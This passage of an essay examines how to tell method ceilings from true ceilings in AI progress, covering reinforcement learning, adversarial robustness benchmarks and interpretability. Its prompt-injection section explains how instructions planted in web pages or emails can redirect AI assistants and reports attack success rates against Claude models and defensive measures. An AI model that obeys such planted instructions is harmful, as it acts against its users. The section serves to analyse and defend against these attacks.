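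### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Models learned to use long answers well mainly through reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. If so, the pretrained (base) model sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

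Their test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had many. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ones.

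An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second, because it no longer uses the approach that sometimes worked. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts, the base model scores 99.4% and the trained model 50%. Training has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

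The Apple study offers some support. On MATH-500, models with and without reasoning had similar pass@k scores with the same token budget. But the reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 edition. They also did better on medium-sized puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues note that the non-reasoning models may have seen more of the older AIME problems in training, which would hide part of the gap. Their comparison is less direct than Yue and colleagues', because a commercial model with its reasoning turned off is not a base model.

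*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if it follows a curriculum, an ordered series of problems. If a model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempts to learn from, so starting with easier problems could help. If the paper is right, the limit Yue and colleagues found applies to particular training recipes, not to reinforcement learning in general.

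High values of k also make the test easier to pass by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer about 63% of the time. A base model can therefore get credit for problems it cannot reason through, unless someone checks its reasoning.

Long tasks have the opposite problem. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, far too rarely for any experiment to detect. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the proof in 37% of attempts. The proof was technically among the base model's possible outputs, but nobody could have obtained it by sampling from the base model.

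## What evidence separates a method ceiling from a true ceiling

The cases from perceptrons to reasoning tests suggest eight ways to tell a method ceiling from a true one, and each can mislead.

### Existence proofs and substitutes

If a person or system already beats a supposed limit using the same information, that existence proof rules out a true ceiling. Human listeners provided one for speech recognition, and translators did for machine translation. The usual mistake is to overlook a difference in information, like the one between IBM's and Microsoft's transcribers, who heard different amounts of each call. Failing to find an existence proof is only weak evidence of a true ceiling, since protein structure prediction had none before AlphaFold 2. An existence proof also doesn't indicate how long it will take to match the performance.

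Researchers can also replace one component of a system with people, or with a perfect substitute such as the correct answer to that step. If the whole system improves a lot, that component was limiting performance. If it doesn't, the bottleneck is probably elsewhere, although a weak later stage can cancel the benefit of a better component. Results from using people can be misleading because people use knowledge that the component's input doesn't contain. The test also finds only improvements that fit the existing design, which was a limitation of the person-detection experiments.

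### Changing the resources or the method

A third test increases one resource, such as data, and keeps the method fixed. If performance rises, the plateau was at least partly a resource limit. If it stays flat, that resource was not the bottleneck, but the method, the task and the benchmark remain possible causes. A setting tuned for the old amount of data can hide the benefit of more data, as it did at first in the object-detection experiments.

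Another test is to keep the resources fixed and change the method. If results improve, the old level was not the true ceiling. If a single new method fails to improve them, that shows very little, because new methods often perform worse at first. When several unrelated methods stop at the same level, there is stronger evidence that the limit is in the task or the test, since otherwise all the methods would have to share a weakness.

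How much stronger depends on how different the methods are. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers predicted American children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 pieces of information collected by age nine. The 160 teams used very different approaches, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Some built models from social theory, and others started with as many variables as they could. The best score for grades was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

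Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. One girl's father died after the last survey available to the teams. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 reported 1.75 because he had attended online school that term from the basement, where he often played video games. No method could have learned of these events from data that ended at age nine, so they contribute to the irreducible error.

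But all the teams also trained on the same 2,121 children, far too few to learn how 12,942 variables combine. The low scores therefore reflect some mixture of irreducible error and a shortage of training data, and Lundberg and colleagues do not claim to know how much each contributes. Comparing children with identical records would measure the irreducible error directly, but with so many variables, practically no two children have identical records.

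### Measured floors and proofs

For some tasks, such comparisons give an independent measurement of the noise floor. If a system performs at that floor, its score cannot meaningfully rise until someone changes the inputs or the test. If it falls short, it has room to improve, though the gap doesn't show how. The measurement is misleading when the two results share an error, as two runs of the same weather model may. Akhtar and colleagues also note that researchers rarely have reliable estimates of a benchmark's noise or ceiling.

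Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that irreducible error always depends on what researchers have measured, and that nobody can know when they have eliminated all the reducible error. This is a fair warning about open-ended questions, such as how predictable a person's life is, but it is too pessimistic when the set of inputs is fixed. For example, ImageNet contains identical photographs with conflicting labels, which limits the accuracy any classifier can reach on it.

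A proof of impossibility can establish a ceiling without any measurements. If the proof covers the system and its assumptions hold, more effort of the same kind will not raise that ceiling. Otherwise, the proof leaves open whether the system has a ceiling, as Minsky and Papert's theorems did for networks with more layers.

The assumptions may be hard to see when the formula is sound physics. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied the machines that print circuits on silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. The smallest detail they can print is

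resolution = k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k covers everything else, including the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. In the late 1970s experts took k to be 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The limit was then 0.24/0.167, or about 1.4 microns.

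The formula was correct, but experts had assumed the wrong values for two of its three numbers. They had ruled out larger lenses partly because larger lenses keep the image sharp over a smaller depth, and chip makers needed a depth three times the resolution. Chip makers later learned to work with a depth about equal to the resolution, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better coatings and process control lowered k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture of 0.5 and k at 0.5, the same wavelength gives a resolution of 0.24 microns. By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns. Meanwhile, IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray machines meant to replace the optical ones.

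### Checking the measure

The last two tests concern the measurement. If a second indicator keeps rising while the first is flat, the first is missing some of the progress. For example, OpenAI's models improved on benchmarks while their pretraining loss stayed nearly flat. If both indicators are flat, the plateau is more likely to be real, though its cause is still unknown. The second indicator can be misleading if developers have trained specifically for it.

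If a score rises when the system gets a larger budget of time, tokens or attempts, the old budget was part of the limit. If the score stays flat over a large increase, the cause is probably something else, but how the system spends its budget also matters, as separate attempts on HealthBench showed. Repeated attempts with feedback can also raise a score through guessing.

### The cases compared

In the table, "paradigm" means a new kind of method and "scale" means more computing power, including power spent on answering.

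| Case | The claim | The real cause | What broke the plateau | Test available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, 1969 | Adding layers would be sterile | Method ceiling of one layer; no good way to train more | Paradigm | Reading the proofs: a two-layer solution to parity was in print |
| Machine translation, 1960 | Machines would never match qualified translators | Method ceiling, then lack of funding | Paradigm, then data and scale | Existence proof: translators |
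| Speech recognition, 2000s | Progress was levelling off far below human accuracy | Method that gained too little from data; too little computing power | Paradigm and scale | Existence proof; varying the data |
| Object detection, 2010–2012 | Performance had plateaued | Templates and hand-designed features | Paradigm, with data from another task | Varying the data; changing the model; human substitutes |
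| Answer keys | Scores stay below 100% | Measurement ceiling | Nothing, unless someone corrects the key | Noise floor: experts recheck answers |
| Protein structures, since 2020 | Scores have levelled off near 90 | Probably experimental error and flexible proteins | Nothing so far | Noise floor: comparing experiments |
| Weather | Daily forecasts fail after about two weeks | Probably a true ceiling for forecasts from observations | Nothing so far | Noise floor: paired simulations |
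| Pretraining, 2024 | Pretraining had hit a wall | At OpenAI, partly the cost of serving larger models | Unclear: paradigm, scale or both | Second indicator: open models' losses on new text |
| ARC-AGI-1, to 2024 | Language models fail on unfamiliar puzzles | Mostly answering in one pass | Paradigm and scale | Changing the method: programs that searched for rules did better |
| Tower of Hanoi, 2025 | Reasoning models face fundamental barriers | Small errors in one long answer | Paradigm: voting on each move | Changing the method: checking each step |
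| ARC-AGI-3, early 2026 | Leading models score below 1% | Partly test software that discarded the models' reasoning | Changed software and newer models | Changing the software, with the same model |

Most of the plateaus that ended did so mainly because of a new method. More data or computing power mattered a great deal, but usually because the new method could use it. In the three cases where the plateau remains, researchers have measured the noise floor, so the claims of a ceiling rest on more than the failure of existing systems.

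The tests in the last column are easy to name now that we know the answers, and none of them would have given a date. Moore's 2003 forecast, for instance, contained no hint that deep networks would replace the core of speech recognisers within ten years.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In a made-up example, a researcher thinks the odds are 1 to 3 that a plateau is a true ceiling rather than a method ceiling, a probability of 25%. To update, she multiplies those odds by the probability of the new evidence under a true ceiling, divided by its probability under a method ceiling.

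She learns that the plateau persisted when a team used ten times as much data. She would expect this under a true ceiling (probability 0.95), but nearly as much under a method ceiling (0.8). The new odds are

(1/3) × (0.95/0.8) ≈ 0.40,

or a probability of about 28%. The experiment was expensive and barely changed her view.

Suppose she had learned instead that two unrelated methods stop at the same level. She gives this a probability of 0.9 under a true ceiling and 0.1 under a method ceiling. The odds of a true ceiling become (1/3) × 9 = 3, a probability of 75%. With both results, the probability is 78%, assuming they are independent given either cause.

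That conclusion depends heavily on the two methods being unrelated. If both learned from the same small sample, they might well stop together under a method ceiling too. Raising the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the 75% to 38%. She has also considered only two causes. A faulty answer key would stop both methods at the same level, so she should check the key first.

A single existence proof can outweigh all this evidence. Suppose a person beats both methods using the same inputs. The researcher gives this result a 2% chance if the ceiling is a true one, since the person may have been lucky or had a hint, and a 50% chance if it is a method ceiling. Her probability of a true ceiling then falls from 78% to about 12%.

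### Have researchers always broken through?

People remember plateaus that ended in breakthroughs better than tasks that researchers gave up on. This is partly why the famous examples support those who doubt a claimed limit, who often reply that researchers have broken through every earlier plateau. A list of proven method ceilings will also consist mostly of plateaus that somebody has already broken, because a breakthrough is the clearest proof that a plateau was a method ceiling.

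Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, provide a rough base rate for how often stalled records later jump. They sorted 1,079 histories of record scores in computer vision and language processing by shape, using data from Papers With Code, a public archive of benchmark scores. The record rose fairly steadily in 460 histories, rose early and then stalled in 378, and stalled first and jumped later in 241. Of the 619 histories with a stall, 39% had a later jump by 2022.

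That percentage is rough. Ott and colleagues included only histories with at least five records over at least a year, which leaves out tasks where researchers made little progress and quit. On the other hand, some of the 378 may have jumped since. The stalled group also mixes three causes that can't be told apart from the shape of a curve: techniques stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the most the benchmark allowed. The figure is still evidence against the claim that stalls always end in a jump, because most of the stalls in this collection had not.

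A plateau can last for decades and still be broken. A method for training multilayer networks became popular 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and IBM's statistical machine translation systems came about two decades after the ALPAC report. Protein structure prediction also improved only slowly for about two decades. Telephone speech recognition stalled for roughly a decade and object detection for about three years, while a voting system got past the Tower of Hanoi limit within months.

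Recent plateaus look shorter partly because a list of broken plateaus leaves out those that haven't ended yet. Among plateaus that began in 2023, the list can include only those that lasted less than four years, so any that will last twenty are missing.

For someone with a deadline, whether a plateau can end matters less than whether it will end in time. If researchers have a 5% chance each year (another invented number) of finding the method that ends a plateau, they will almost surely find it eventually. But their chance of finding it is 14% within three years and 40% within ten, and it takes 59 years to pass 95%. It can therefore be sensible to plan as if a plateau will last ten years even if it is only a method ceiling.

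### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known attempt to say which plateaus will end, and how. Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls until a general method that uses much more computing power breaks through. He gives four examples. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and 20 years later search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat rules about words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

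Based on Sutton's argument, a forecaster can check whether a stalled method depends on hand-built knowledge and whether it still improves with more computing power. Object detection fits the argument well. Speech recognition fits less neatly than Sutton suggests, because the hidden Markov models that won the contest of the 1970s later hit a plateau, which shows that a general method that learns from data can also have a ceiling.

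Newer evidence is mixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training language models to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing them worked examples. A model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure its answers and check its work, while a model with a trillion parameters learned to do both without one. This illustrates Sutton's pattern well, but a comparison of two models cannot show how general the pattern is.

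*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which built-in symmetry kept its advantage as the networks grew. Sutton, by contrast, names symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms in exactly the same way, so building that rule into a network introduces no error. Rules about how people recognise speech were only approximations, and programs that relied on them made errors as a result.

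*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the lesson holds only in stable conditions with plenty of data, and that simple models with built-in knowledge do better when data is scarce and conditions change. Chess and Go are extreme examples of stable, data-rich conditions, since their rules never change and a program can generate as many games as needed. This limit seems right for datasets like Fragile Families, but it is harder to apply to language models, which learn so much from other text that they may need few examples of a new task.

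Sutton chose his examples after the fact, and all four ended in success. His argument is a better guide to what kind of method will end a plateau than to when the plateau will end. No amount of search can raise a true ceiling, because search cannot recover information that the inputs do not contain.

### Diminishing returns

Sutton's optimism rests on computing power becoming exponentially cheaper. Critics, including the technology writer Ramez Naam in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), reply that each further step in AI also costs more than the last. Some researchers expect AI systems to improve AI so effectively that each improvement leads to further ones. Naam estimates from current data that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

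Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the relation follows a power law, a tenfold increase in tokens goes with about 25% more experiments. The comparison is only suggestive, because experiments also need processors and the count doesn't measure whether they got better. Naam also argues that running more AI agents in parallel mainly solves problems faster and does much less to help them solve harder ones. If so, agents would help least with the conceptual advances that ended most of the plateaus in the table.

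Smith (2026) sets out the replies in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models could not add reliably in 2023 but have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In both fields, he says, a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take the middle position that progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more.

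Naam's September article also argued that there was no sign yet of acceleration. That claim has held up worst, given METR's findings and the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026. His argument about rising costs has held up better. But diminishing returns are not a ceiling. A curve that needs ten times the resources for each equal step has no upper limit, and it keeps rising as long as someone can pay for them. Naam himself expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

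### When everyone works on the same method

Rising costs could delay the next new method, and researchers may also stop looking for one. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how unevenly the papers' main keywords were distributed, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after 2017, the year of the first transformer. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

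Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by counting a noun as an active idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas rose towards a fitted maximum and then fell below it. The fall was modest after the 2012 image classifier AlexNet and severe after the transformer. The number has begun to bend downwards again since large language models arrived, but they say the period after 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

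Their explanation is that a bigger success attracts more researchers and leaves fewer alternatives from which to build its successor. The data fit this explanation but cannot establish it. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) notes that researchers can describe new methods in familiar words, and that investment and computing power grew while the transformer spread. Much industrial research is also unpublished, so the papers may miss some of the remaining variety.

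If the explanation is right, it weakens one of the most useful tests for a true ceiling, which is whether unrelated methods stop at the same level. When nearly every leading system is a transformer trained on similar text, systems that stop at the same level are hardly using unrelated methods. In the worked example, whether the methods are unrelated makes the difference between 75% and 38%.

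## Image classifiers that withstand tampered inputs, and the claim that prompt injection is permanent

Research on image classifiers that resist tampering also relies heavily on one approach. Small changes to a photograph, often too faint for people to notice, can make an ordinary classifier mistake a horse for a dog. RobustBench is the standard leaderboard for classifiers that withstand such changes. Its ten best entries on the most popular test all use a version of the WideResNet network design and depend on adversarial training. The best of them still fails on about a quarter of the images.

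### The record since 2018

The test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. An attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of the 10,000 test images that a classifier gets right whatever change the attacker makes within that bound. Nobody can try every change, so testers use a set of search programs called AutoAttack. The measured score is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search may find changes that fool the classifier and that AutoAttack missed.

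Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

max over |δ| ≤ 8/255 of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y),

where x is the image (with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1), y is its correct label and δ is the alteration. For each image, the procedure looks for an alteration that does a lot of damage, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer anyway.

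| Year | Record holder | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Network without adversarial training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | New ways of varying the training images | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images, modified network | 93.3% | 71.1% |
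| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

RobustBench lists no CIFAR-10 entry from 2025 or 2026. Its reported scores need checking. The second-placed entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), reported 75.28% for a modified version of the 2024 record holder, but a stronger search for tampered inputs lowered the figure to 73.10%. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

### A trade-off, or a shortage of data?

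In 2018, researchers proposed two theories of why robustness was so hard to achieve. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that robustness can conflict with accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose one feature of an image matches the correct class 95% of the time and is too strong for an attacker to alter. Another 10,000 features are faint, each leaning towards the correct class by only 0.03, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the faint features is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each one by 0.06 can make them all lean towards the wrong class, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

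In this model, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and e = 1%, the limit is 19%. The theorem assumes that no feature is both fully reliable and hard to alter. If people can still name the object in an altered photograph, the image must contain better features than the theorem assumes, and the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy comes from what networks learn rather than from the task.

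Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proposed the other theory, that robustness needs more data. They studied two classes of points with bell-curve noise in d dimensions. With a suitable amount of noise, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning method. This result too depends on the assumed data. In a second model, where each feature has only two possible values before tampering, a simple non-linear step removed the need for extra examples.

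The leaderboard supports the data theory. One network design, WideResNet-70-16, reached 57.1% robust accuracy with only CIFAR-10's own training images, 65.9% with extra images and 70.7% with 50 million synthetic ones, though the training recipes also differed somewhat. The generator that made the synthetic images was trained on CIFAR-10, so the last result shows that 57.1% was not the highest robust accuracy achievable from those training images.

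The trade-off has been less rigid than the theorem might suggest, since the record holders have improved on both measures, but it hasn't disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The ten most robust were 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scores 99.5%.

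### One curve with three limits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether scale alone could close the gap. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They used several image generators and measured quality by FID, a score that is 0 when synthetic images match the statistics of real ones. Their main scaling law extends the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models:

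L = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16 + 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89·(1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23,

where L is a loss that covers both ordinary and altered images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. They converted loss into robust accuracy with a fitted straight line, accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75·L. With perfect synthetic images and unlimited N and D, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy about 90%. With their best generator, whose FID was 1.65, the accuracy levels off at about 84%.

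They used the scaling laws to choose the size of a new network, which had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. It set the 73.71% record. The formula gives almost the same figure for a network of that size, so its constants can divide the 26% error into parts:

| Source of the error | Points | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network too small | 4 | Resource limit |
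| Too few training images | 6 | Resource limit |
| Imperfect synthetic images | 6 | Method ceiling |
| What remains with perfect images and unlimited size | 10 | Largely a measurement ceiling |

The resource limit is very hard to overcome, because according to the formula, ten times the computing power would add only about 2.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. They call for better algorithms and network designs. As with Moore's forecast for speech recognition, a method that needs this much computation has in effect reached its ceiling.

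The 90% asymptote is less certain than the fit near the data. A second formula, fitted to more of the runs, gives a lowest loss of 0.52, which corresponds to an asymptote of about 87%. Both formulas describe only WideResNets.

### What people saw in the altered images

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network to find out whether the last ten points reflected a flaw in the formula or in the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the alteration had made, for instance, a horse look like a dog.

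If people would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's asymptote. Excluding the invalid images raises people's accuracy to 96.46% and the network's from 73.71% to 79.49%. The test therefore has a measurement ceiling much like the one that wrong answer keys cause, except that here the attack makes the key wrong. The 727 invalid images, out of 10,000, account for about seven of the roughly ten points by which people fall short of 100% on the whole set.

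The close match between 90.46% and the asymptote is partly luck. The three colleagues tested, a very small sample, averaged about 64% on the altered images. That was 25% lower than on the untouched versions, so they also missed more than a tenth of the untouched ones. Some of their errors came from small, blurry photographs rather than from the attack. But the alterations were meant to fool a network, and an attacker who targeted people might do more damage, so 90% may be too high an estimate of human robustness.

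A smaller demonstration supports the same conclusion. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw two altered images and a short list of classes. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the classifier, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain.

But people and robust classifiers still categorize some images differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because whenever one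 in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, is more informative. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The images were not small alterations of photographs, so the study doesn't measure the ceiling on CIFAR-10, but it is good evidence that present methods don't produce classifiers that categorize images as people do.

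### A different network design

A change of method has already slightly beaten the 2024 record. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a transformer that processes images as a grid of patches, and reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% and an ordinary accuracy of 95.76%. These are 1.3 and 2.1 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' results. The new result is not on RobustBench, so it has had less scrutiny than the official record.

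Researchers had long thought that transformers were unsuitable for small datasets like this one. Wu and colleagues found that a transformer needed a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Switching from the optimiser that WideResNets normally use raised its ordinary accuracy from 75% to 94%.

Longer training then raised the larger transformer's robust accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0%, so this design was still improving when the experiments ended. The leaderboard has had no new entries since 2024, possibly because fewer researchers are working on CIFAR-10. If so, the current plateau is partly due to reduced effort.

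### The claim about prompt injection

Language models have a similar weakness, called *prompt injection*. An assistant that reads web pages or emails for its user may follow an instruction that someone has planted in them. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly fix the problem. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

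The NCSC starts its argument with an older attack on databases. On a badly written website, text that a visitor types into a form can end up running as a database command. Programmers solved this by sending the command separately, with empty slots for the visitor's text. The database never executes anything in a slot. This works because the database handles commands and data differently.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it uses all of them to predict the next token. Developers can train the model to give their own instructions priority. They can also mark outside text as data or add a program that looks for suspicious passages. These measures make the model less likely to obey an instruction planted in the page, but none of them guarantees that it won't.

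### A limit of the models or of the task?

Like Bar-Hillel's, the argument draws a conclusion about what may never be possible from how current models work. Neither the NCSC nor OpenAI offers a proof, whereas a later section covers limits on language models that have been formally proved. A future network could receive outside text through a separate channel, or with a label on each token that could not be faked within the text. Either design would give the network a reliable record of where each sentence came from.

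Knowing the sentence's source would help an assistant decide whether to act on it, but wouldn't be enough. If a user asks the assistant to install a program by following the steps on a web page, it has to take instructions from the page, so a rule as strict as the database's would make it useless for the job. The assistant has to judge which instructions serve the user, and sometimes it can't tell from the text. For example, a request from a colleague's email account may look the same whether the colleague or a thief wrote it. Because of such cases, any assistant that sees only the message has a true ceiling below perfection.

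Other tasks have no such ceiling. A program that translates or summarises a document never needs to follow instructions in it, so the right behaviour is always clear. If a planted instruction changes the summary, the method is at fault.

People show that good performance doesn't require the kind of firm boundary that databases have. A recruiter reads her manager's instructions and an applicant's CV with the same eyes, but she will normally ignore a CV that tells her to approve the applicant. People also fall for scams, however, so their example doesn't prove that every attack can be stopped. OpenAI makes the same comparison with scams but gives no figures for how often people are deceived. Without testing people and models on comparable attacks, nobody can say which resist them better.

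The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, since people can learn to spot scams, whereas OpenAI has to find a technical fix for its own product. Prompt injection also differs from scams in practice, because an attacker can rehearse against a model many times and then use what works against everyone who has the same model.

The NCSC recommends limiting what a model can do with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgment. One simple rule is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email then cannot send money, even if it follows an instruction injected in the email. The ceiling on the model's reliability therefore need not be a ceiling on the safety of the whole system, but the restrictions make the assistant somewhat less useful, just as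 robust classifiers lose some accuracy on untampered inputs.

### Defenders' measurements

Anthropic's published tests show how much an attack's success rate depends on the setting and the number of attempts. The figures below come from reports in The Decoder and VentureBeat.

| Claude model | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
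| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 1 | 7.0% without safeguards, 2.1% with |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same general test | 15 | 2.0% |
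| Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results, which show that safeguards helped but did not stop a persistent attacker in the more open setting. The restricted coding environment probably gave the attacker fewer opportunities. VentureBeat also reported the Opus 4.8 coding results, which are worse than the older model's, most likely because the tests differed.

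According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong prompt injection attack on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some scenarios evidently resisted attack far better than others, which suggests that developers could make the weaker ones safer too.

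The newest of these results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is the clearest sign of progress, because both models were given the same test. The zero in the browser calls for more caution, because even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with it. Real attackers also look for scenarios that a test left out, and several image classifiers' scores on RobustBench fell when somebody searched harder for attacks.

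These rates show no sign of a plateau in 2026, so they don't support the idea that defences have reached a ceiling. They also don't refute the claim that prompt injection will never be fully solved, because that claim is about whether the rate can reach zero and stay there. A company deciding what an assistant may do might accept a 2% attack success rate after 15 attempts if the worst outcome is a bad summary, but not if the assistant can empty a bank account.

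## Interpretability: whether neural networks can be fully taken apart

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to describe a neural network's computation in parts that people can understand. A company that could read an assistant's computation as well as its output might notice that a planted instruction had influenced the assistant before the assistant acted on it. The most ambitious researchers want a complete description, like an engineer's account of a circuit board. In 2024, a scaling law fitted to their main tool included an error that would remain however large the tool became. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since stopped treating complete description as their main goal.

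Neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, are the obvious parts to start with, but a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. On that view, the understandable parts are patterns across neurons, which researchers need a tool to find.

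### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called its *activation*, h. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simpler network that rewrites h using a learned dictionary of n directions, where n is much larger than the length of h. It computes

a = φ(W₁·h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂·a + b₂.

The columns of W₂ are the directions, and the numbers in a give the amount of each direction to add. The function φ sets most of those numbers to zero, so ĥ is a sum of a few directions and a constant. In one common design, training minimises

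|h − ĥ|² + λ·Σ|aᵢ|.

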